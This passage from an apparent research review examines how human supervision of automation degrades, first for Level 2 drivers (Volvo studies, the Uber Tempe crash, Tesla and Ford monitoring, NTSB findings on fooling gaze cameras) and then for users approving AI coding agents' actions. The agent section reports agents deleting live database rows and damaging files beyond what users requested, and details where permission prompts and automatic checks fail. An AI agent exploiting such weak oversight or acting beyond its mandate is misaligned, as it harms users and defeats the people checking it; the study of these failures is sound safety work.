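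Both results rest on very little driving. In the footage analysed from the second fortnight, groups A and B together drove with Pilot Assist for 1.6 hours, and only about 20 minutes of that involved a secondary task. A single long secondary task, such as eating a meal, could noticeably shift the percentages. Group C's figures are more reliable because they come from almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist driving.

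Group C's drivers may have gained experience faster, which could explain why the group seems to contradict the idea that inattention builds with experience. In the analysed footage from the first fortnight, they averaged two hours each on Pilot Assist, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for drivers in the other groups. If they grew comfortable within a few days, a two-week average would hide the change. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that people who drive a lot on the roads where the system works well may start multitasking sooner.

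Other differences between the groups could also explain this result. The researchers recruited group C by highway mileage, and its training stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas the training for groups A and B stressed its limits. Group C also had the newest software. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

The analysts also measured what drivers did with their hands, an imperfect guide to attention. They counted someone who held a phone while watching the road as distracted, but not someone who was daydreaming with both hands on the wheel. In group C, holding a phone was the largest single category of distraction across all driving, and drivers actively manipulated one for less than 1 per cent of their time on Pilot Assist. Drivers recorded as distracted 30 per cent of the time therefore did not necessarily have their eyes off the road for that long.

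### A paid supervisor in Tempe

The Volvo drivers were ordinary motorists, but a trained operator who was paid to watch an Uber test car failed in much the same way in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software was a prototype that Uber hoped to bring to Level 4. Until then, the operator's job was like that of a Level 2 driver.

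The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

- About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards a phone.
- At 5.6 seconds, the software detected the pedestrian. It then kept changing its classification, between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never predicted where the pedestrian would go.
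- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised an emergency. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over.
- At about 1 second, the operator looked up, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash.

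The operator had completed three weeks of training and supervised the same route 73 times. Uber had never reprimanded them and had given them a performance award a few months earlier. The operator told investigators that they had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Their phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and they had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

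Tiredness is a poor explanation for the operator's distraction. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, investigators found no evidence of fatigue, and the operator had started streaming before the trip began. The NTSB attributed the distraction to complacency. It could also be called misconduct, because Uber banned phone use at the wheel. Both explanations can be true, since an operator who expected the car to fail at any moment would be unlikely to watch television. But one crash doesn't show how many of Uber's 254 operators in Tempe were doing the same.

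Uber had also made lapses more likely and harder to catch. Five months before the crash, it began sending out test cars with one operator instead of two. A camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

The NTSB's conclusion that research consistently finds humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures is too sweeping. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which the NTSB cites as evidence of complacency, participants monitored very well when they had no other task. The Tempe operator had taken on another task, and Uber had added one by making the remaining operator log events on the tablet as well as watch the road.

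### Evidence that drivers stay alert

The main contrary evidence comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They studied recordings of Tesla drivers, who used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, for 34.8 per cent of their miles. They identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and judged that the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time in every one. They called this "functional vigilance". According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the technology forum Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem had developed in about 90 per cent of cases.

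This study covers far more driving than the Volvo studies, and it measures something closer to safety, since a driver who is eating can still brake when necessary. But the researchers started from moments when Autopilot disengaged, which makes failures hard to find. If a driver missed a hazard and the car got through it anyway, there would usually have been no disengagement to examine. The researchers were likely to count only failures with visible consequences, and the recordings contained no crashes.

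The sample was also unusual. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* points out that the long-term participants were Tesla owners, some of them recruited through online forums for Tesla enthusiasts. Other participants drove MIT's cars after background checks and more training than an ordinary buyer gets. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, discloses a personal dispute with Fridman, but his criticisms can be checked against the study's design.

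Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have helped keep drivers vigilant, because drivers had learned where it struggled. That fits the 1993 experiment, in which automation whose reliability varied kept people alert. If this explanation is right, drivers' vigilance in 2019 is a poor guide to their vigilance with better software.

A later analysis of data from the same MIT programme was less reassuring. It covered 290 Autopilot disengagements and found that drivers looked away from the road more when the system was on, as reported by Loveday (2021) in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study* and by Electrek. Both findings can be true, because drivers may look away more often and still look back in time in nearly every case. However, a single failure to look back in time can cause a fatal crash.

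### Hands-free systems

Newer Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which removes another reason to stay engaged. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a 2025 paper on warning sounds, summarises earlier findings that drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems scatter their gaze more, look less at the centre of the road, and glance less often at the places where hazards appear. The paper links these changes to a weaker grasp of the situation and poorer performance when the driver has to take over.

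Some owners of these systems seem to misunderstand their own role. Slashdot's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars As Self-Driving* (2022) describes an IIHS survey of 600 regular users. In it, 53 per cent of people with General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of people with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The survey measured reported comfort, not observed behaviour, and buyers who already trusted automation may have chosen the more capable systems.

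Habits formed with automation can also be dangerous when it is off. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes a 2026 crash involving Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. Shanahan bent down to pick up a phone, wrongly believing the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic.

### When drivers choose to switch it on

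In the Volvo studies, the volunteers decided when to use Pilot Assist, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the distraction the automation caused. A driver may turn the system on because they already want to eat breakfast. Drivers may also save it for straight, quiet roads, where they would have relaxed anyway. Comparing the same person with and without automation doesn't solve this, because the roads and the driver's plans can still differ between the two.

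Drivers' choice of whether to use the system can also distort the trend over time. All three groups used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight. Reagan and colleagues think that some cautious drivers tried the system, disliked it and stopped using it. If they are right, the later figures come disproportionately from people who were comfortable with it, and average distraction could rise even if no driver became more distracted.

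None of the road studies varied the car's reliability in a controlled way. The software updates came closest, but recruitment and training changed too. The evidence that reliability itself lowers attention therefore comes more from laboratory studies than from road studies.

Researchers can decide who uses the automation and where, instead of leaving that choice to drivers. In *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) tested 30 people on two set stretches of highway, with and without Level 2 automation, before and after six weeks of everyday practice. As Reagan and colleagues describe the results, the drivers' mental workload after practice was higher with the automation on than when they drove manually. Workload with the automation fell between the two tests, but only on the simpler highway. The drivers knew they were being tested, which may have kept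 them working harder than on an ordinary commute. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice always makes people disengage.

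## What driver monitoring detects and what it misses

Most Level 2 cars include engagement monitoring, which means automatic checks on whether the supervisor, here the driver, is paying attention. These checks use, for example, steering-wheel sensors or eye-tracking cameras. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A car can only detect what the driver's hands, head and eyes are doing, and its designers must decide what to infer from that.

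### From a sensor to an emergency stop

Monitoring works as a chain, and each step rests on an assumption about the driver.

| Step | What the car measures or does | What its designers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Registers turning force on the wheel, hand contact, or the direction of the head and eyes | The signal reflects attention |
| Rule | Compares the signal with a time limit | A driver who stays within the limit is attentive |
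| Alerts | Shows lights and text, then adds sound or vibration | A driver who responds is supervising again |
| Emergency stop | Slows to a crawl or a standstill | A driver who ignores every alert cannot or will not take over |
| Lockout | Keeps the automation off, often for the rest of the trip | Losing the feature discourages the next lapse |

Steering-wheel sensors can work as intended and still give a misleading signal about whether the driver is paying attention. A torque sensor measures turning force, so it can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel and register a push from a knee as a hand. A touch sensor detects the resting hand, but the driver may be texting with the other.

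Early systems needed very little from the driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds during that time.

A camera gives more direct evidence. In Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. In the version the NTSB examined, a driver who looked elsewhere continuously for five seconds counted as distracted, and the car showed a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still didn't look up, the car added a continuous sound and an alert the driver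 could feel. Finally, it braked to about 10 km/h, or to a stop if it could not detect the lane lines.

Mueller and colleagues explain that such sequences start gently because a loud first alert would annoy drivers and might startle them into swerving or braking hard. Sound and vibration come later because a driver who is looking away won't see a visual warning. However, this approach delays the strongest alerts for the least attentive drivers.

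Ford designed the BlueCruise camera to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature monitors steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering by hand.

### How Tesla drivers learned the reminder

To study how people respond to such a chain over a month, Mueller and colleagues analysed video of 14 drivers who were new to partial automation and had each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Autopilot at that time judged attention only by force on the steering wheel, although the cars had a camera facing the driver.

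A reminder began silently on the central touchscreen, with a grey icon of two hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car beeped. In the last stage, the car sounded a continuous tone, made an emergency slowdown and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. Drivers could end the sequence earlier by nudging the wheel, rolling a dial on it or pressing a stalk.

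The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They stopped 98 per cent of these at the silent stage. The remaining 72 escalated, and 16 ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
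| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Over the month, drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the system's timing, mostly within the first week, and used it to find "windows of opportunity" for other activities.

Drivers took about three seconds on average to stop a silent reminder, but responding quickly did not mean that they had gone back to supervising. They spent an estimated 26 per cent of the ten seconds before a silent reminder on activities unrelated to driving, and 23 per cent of the ten seconds after it. Many let go of the wheel again soon after the reminder ended, and by the fourth week they did so about a second sooner than in the first. Around these reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share spent looking away from both the road and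 the touchscreen rose by nine.

The reminder itself drew some attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77 per cent of the time before a silent reminder but only 56 per cent during it, mainly because they were looking at the touchscreen, where the reminder appeared.

The torque sensor also did not reliably detect whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts that the researchers could check. Drivers also stopped 126 reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands.

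IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that if a system trains people to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a driver who sometimes "forgot to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car beeped and made them take over. The driver treats nudging as a chore that the car requires, separate from watching the road. Like filling in the written log that Bainbridge described, nudging can be done without paying attention.

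The training effect is plausible, but the study cannot show how much it reduced drivers' attention overall. The researchers examined only the seconds around each reminder, so a driver who became more distracted near reminders may or may not have become more distracted in general. All 14 drivers received the reminders, so there was no comparison group that used Autopilot without them. Twelve of the 16 lockouts came from one driver.

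### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) reports that only one of the first 14 systems, Teammate on the Lexus LS, was rated acceptable. Two were rated marginal and 11 poor.

| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect a covered camera, a hidden face, a downward gaze, and hands that are off the wheel or, in hands-free systems, holding an object | 0 of 14 |
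| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 seconds | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedures | A slowdown within 35 seconds, a call for help, and a lockout for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
| Safety features | No automation unless seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention are in use | 3 of 14 |

To test attention reminders, an IIHS driver deliberately looked away from the road and, in hands-free cars, held a foam block the size of a phone. Lexus's Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. One of Nissan's systems gave its first two kinds of alert after about six seconds, then pulsed the brakes at around 21 seconds, about a second past the deadline for that step. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. Three, including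 another system on the same Lexus model, took no emergency action however long the driver ignored them.

Even with a system that meets these deadlines, a car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres in the ten seconds allowed before the two-part alert, and more than a kilometre before the slowdown has to begin.

IIHS also rates whether a system keeps the driver involved. It marks a system down for changing lanes without the driver's input, or for switching off lane centring when the driver makes a small steering correction, because drivers then learn not to steer. GM's Super Cruise did both, though it was the only system to meet every emergency requirement.

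The results apply to the particular models and software versions tested. IIHS tested Tesla's systems, for example, on software that preceded a December 2023 recall, and it expected carmakers to improve their systems quickly through updates. In its March 2026 review of the field, the NTSB still cited the 2024 test procedure. It noted that Consumer Reports also rates Level 2 systems and disagrees with IIHS about some of the same cars.

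Both of Ford's systems did well on the parts of the test that concern attention, although their overall rating was poor. They passed every reminder requirement, and their only reported failure in driver monitoring was not detecting when the driver's hands were occupied with another task.

### Two fatal crashes with a camera watching

Days before IIHS published those ratings, two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The NTSB recovered driver-monitoring data from both cars, which let it compare what the drivers were probably doing with how the software classified it.

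Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because at that speed the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect the emergency braking to activate in such conditions. The driver was therefore the only safeguard likely to work, but the owner's manual did not mention the cruise control's limitation above 65 mph.

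In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, his eyes moved like this:

- central screen, 1.4 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- central screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- central screen, 1 second
- road, 0.2 seconds

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, yet the system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected a glance at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. Under that rule, a driver could look away for about 95 per cent of a journey without triggering an alert.

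Earlier in the trip, the alerts had worked as Ford intended. The driver received alerts 29 and eight seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds. He looked back at the road both times, but within about three seconds of the later alert he was looking at the screen again. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

Koopman proposes asking whether the monitoring in such a crash detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk. In San Antonio, the system detected the long looks away but not the rapid switching that followed, and the car held an almost constant speed up to the collision. Koopman would have the car drive more cautiously until the driver is attentive again, so that the system reduces the danger as well as alerting the driver.

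A different failure occurred in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, when a Ford Mach-E travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. The driver monitoring system recorded the Ford's driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. The camera's photograph from two seconds before impact shows her upright, with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

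Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E and had a driver look at a phone held in the same place. The system classified him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sat low on the steering column and could not see an object above the wheel. Koopman lists this position, along with wearing sunglasses, among known ways to fool gaze-tracking cameras.

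The test proves that the system would have allowed her to use a phone, but not that she was using one, though the NTSB considers it likely. She was also speeding and impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment, so better gaze tracking alone might not have prevented the crash.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB compared Ford's rules with those of Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, which sets stricter conditions for its top ratings.

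| | Ford system in the crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Must be detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Euro NCAP's rules suit the San Antonio driver's pattern of glances much better, because a brief look up would not reset the count. A warning under those rules might still have come too late for him. If he looked at the road for two seconds after the last alert, the count would have restarted and reached only four seconds by the time of the collision. The NTSB says only that Ford's failure to count short glances may have been a factor.

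The board recommended that NHTSA require monitoring in all new Level 2 cars that warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, detects whether they are looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long their eyes are off the road. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far above the speed limit the system can go.

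In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring and then require carmakers to meet them. By March 2026, NHTSA had done research but set no standard. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and extended the rule to all new cars from July 2026.

### Eyes on the hazard, and still a crash

Better cameras can show where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver understands that the car needs help. The best evidence for this is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), the Volvo test-track study from O'Connor's column. Alerts kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers still let the car hit an object.

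Across three experiments, 106 drivers used automation that was highly reliable but needed supervision. After the automation had worked well for 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not avoid the object, so the driver had to.

In *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, Ljung Aust (2020) counts 21 crashes among the 76 drivers in the main comparison (28 per cent). Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch because the drivers expected the car to act.

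These drivers kept watching the road but had stopped judging whether to act. A monitoring system that measured their gaze perfectly would have found nothing wrong, because no camera can detect this form of complacency.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021), drivers crashed about as often whether or not they were required to keep their hands on the wheel. By contrast, when a different system, which drivers did not have to supervise, told them to take over shortly before a hazard became visible, all of them did so and none collided. Because of the request, they did not have to guess whether the car would cope.

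The 28 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the crash rate on real roads, because people on a test track may assume that the researchers would not let them come to harm, and because driving over a garbage bag can be a sensible choice. The results do show that drivers can look at a hazard without acting in time, and a later simulator study supports this. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers under automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people driving manually, although they were not slower to look at the hazard, apart from one result that may be due to chance.

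### The case for monitoring

Monitoring still has some use. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road in the Volvo track experiments, and a driver who is looking at a hazard has a chance to respond that a driver reading a message does not. In the same experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object.

Escalation also seems to shorten the longest lapses. The Autopilot drivers' rate of escalated reminders fell by 64 per cent between the first and fourth weeks. These sequences averaged 18 seconds and would have been especially dangerous when the driver was really inattentive. Mueller, the study's lead author, told IIHS that escalating reminders that use several kinds of signal are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior".

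It is harder to say whether the change made driving safer. Per 1,000 miles, drivers in the fourth week had about three fewer escalated reminders than in the first, but about 70 more silent ones. IIHS raises the possibility that this is safer overall, if risk rises steeply with the length of a lapse, but also that it could be more dangerous if short lapses become so frequent that the driver never regains awareness of the traffic. It does not settle which is right. The evidence also comes from a torque sensor, so it is of little use for estimating how much a well-designed camera system would reduce long glances away from the road.

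Lockouts have a more certain benefit, because they work even on people who learn nothing from them. Three of the four drivers who lost access to Autopilot tried to switch it back on during the same trip, one of them two seconds later, but the car kept it off. The evidence that lockouts also act as a deterrent is mixed. The driver with 12 lockouts responded faster as the weeks went by, but this improvement took many repetitions.

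Mueller and colleagues suggest that alerts should start earlier, escalate faster, and take account of how the driver has behaved during the trip. A driver who keeps clearing reminders and then letting go of the wheel would get less time on each occasion. They present this as an idea to test, but it would at least make repeatedly nudging the wheel less rewarding.

The NTSB regards Ford's combination of gaze tracking and steering sensors as an improvement on steering sensors alone, but it thinks automation designed to keep drivers involved is a stronger approach than monitoring. It cites research on systems that let the driver share the steering. Such a system holds the lane less precisely, so the driver can feel that it is imperfect and relies on it less. This benefits only cars that require hands on the wheel, and both Fords were in hands-free mode.

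## How users' checking of agent actions changes with experience

Researchers can test supervision more directly with permission prompts than with a camera aimed at a driver, because they can show people a dangerous request and count how many refuse it. Anthropic paid for such a test in 2026, with a design similar to the Volvo track experiments.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

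The testers refused the command 143 times, which gives a catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that a supervisor or automatic check stops) of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's catch rate did not change with session length.

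The decline resembles the one in drivers, but it explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83 per cent of them even early in a session. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, much as the nine Volvo drivers in group C were already heavily distracted in their first fortnight.

### Weaknesses in the experiment

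The testers weren't working on their own code. A command that would be disastrous at work, such as one that wipes a database, does little harm in a practice environment, so testers who thought nothing was at stake had little reason to refuse it. However, knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Repeating the study with developers working on their own projects would be more informative than using a larger sample of paid testers.

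Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the drop from 17 to 5 per cent comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say that it placed the prompt at random. Careful readers get through fewer prompts in an hour, so the testers who had already answered 50 may have included more fast clickers, and they may also have had harder tasks. Even if the decline is real, its cause is unclear, because a tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has also been working for longer. Comparing sessions of equal length with different numbers of prompts would help separate approval fatigue from ordinary tiredness.

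Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused harmless prompts. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was deciding whether to make auto mode the default. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic has also published less favourable results from an earlier test, in which the automatic check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

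Evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm however carefully users read the approval prompts.

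### When people do refuse

People without a software background caught far more in a different experiment. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, and blocked about 60 per cent of the seven that went beyond the assigned task.

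Their answers depended heavily on the action. While 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About a third allowed it to read private messages.

Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions the participants saw were unwanted, the prompts described each action in plain language, and they finished all their decisions in less than two and a half minutes on average. Refusing a $25 lounge pass is also partly a matter of taste and doesn't take the technical judgement needed to refuse a dangerous command. The two catch rates are not directly comparable, but Yan's result shows that people don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen.

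Reducing the number of prompts did not clearly help. For another group, a model allowed eight of the required actions automatically and asked about the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. Yan found that these participants blocked 54 per cent of the unwanted actions. A session of 18 actions may be too short for approval fatigue to develop, so the result is weak evidence about a developer's full working day.

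### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it.

Suppose a share *p* of prompts is dangerous. A user catches a share *c* of the dangerous ones and refuses a share *f* of the harmless ones. The share of all prompts refused is then

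*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous prompts approves 99.9 per cent of all prompts, while a user who refuses nothing approves 100 per cent. The approval rate therefore barely differs between a user who catches every dangerous prompt and one who catches none. Unless dangerous prompts are much more common than this, most of the 3 per cent that users refuse must be harmless actions that they did not want.

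The tester experiment makes the 3 per cent look more worrying. After 50 prompts, testers refused about 5 per cent of dangerous commands, close to the rate at which ordinary users refuse all prompts. The two groups were different people in different settings, but we would expect similar rates if people had almost stopped telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude presents for approval. This suggests they will push back when they have something substantial to judge. But they may not be reading plans more carefully, since a plan covers the whole approach and gives them more to disagree with. Nobody can calculate what share of bad plans users catch without knowing how many of the plans deserved rejection.

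For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people checked the agent's actions varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving actions out of fatigue.

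A user can read every word of an approval prompt and still not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

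Standing permissions are better evidence that people have stopped checking, because they remove the prompt. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing Claude to run some commands without asking. Five per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent had rules for general-purpose tools such as Python, which can run almost any code, so these rules have much the same effect. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

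In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 study participants reported using "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. But a broad permission rule can also be sensible. If the agent works on a disposable copy of the code in an isolated environment, the user loses little by letting it run.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The tester experiment measured change within a session. A study Anthropic published in February 2026 instead compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking about each action, in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40 per cent.

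People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The higher rate suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention, because they should then have interrupted less.

Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users still monitor the agent, even though they no longer approve each step.

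Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so auto-approve use may have risen partly because people found a setting they would have preferred from the start.

Longer turns could also lead users to interrupt a larger share of turns without paying more attention. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. If new and experienced users differed by that much, new users who interrupted 5 per cent of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, while experienced users who interrupted 9 per cent would interrupt 0.75 times per 100. This is an illustration, because the study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience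 with Claude Code.

Users who interrupt more often may not catch more dangerous actions. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent they already had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed.

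The number of interventions also depends on how much help the agent needs. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions doesn't by itself mean that the staff had become careless.

As in the Volvo studies, dropout could also distort the trend, because users who disliked giving the agent freedom may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

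### Complacency or a better way of supervising

There is some evidence that giving an agent more freedom can be a skill. Anthropic rated users' expertise in about 400,000 sessions and looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests. It found such evidence in 15 per cent of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble, even though they let Claude do more work per instruction.

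These results cover whether people got what they wanted, but not whether they prevented harm. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was the user correcting Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went well may therefore have made its user look more expert.

A survey of 203 developers gives more support to the complacency reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by reviewing actions more closely or using more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy on a kind of work also approved actions without close review more often. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards.

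Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

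The survey relies on developers' self-reports, and a tendency among some people to choose high numbers on rating scales could explain some of the links between autonomy and loose approval. Loose approval is not always careless, and developers were least likely to approve without careful checking when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files. About 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so some may have shifted their attention from approval prompts to the agent's work as it ran, as Anthropic suggests.

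About a third of the developers said they had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. More common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent). People who watch a running agent may therefore be better at keeping it on task than at stopping the rare destructive command.

### What better advice did to recruiters

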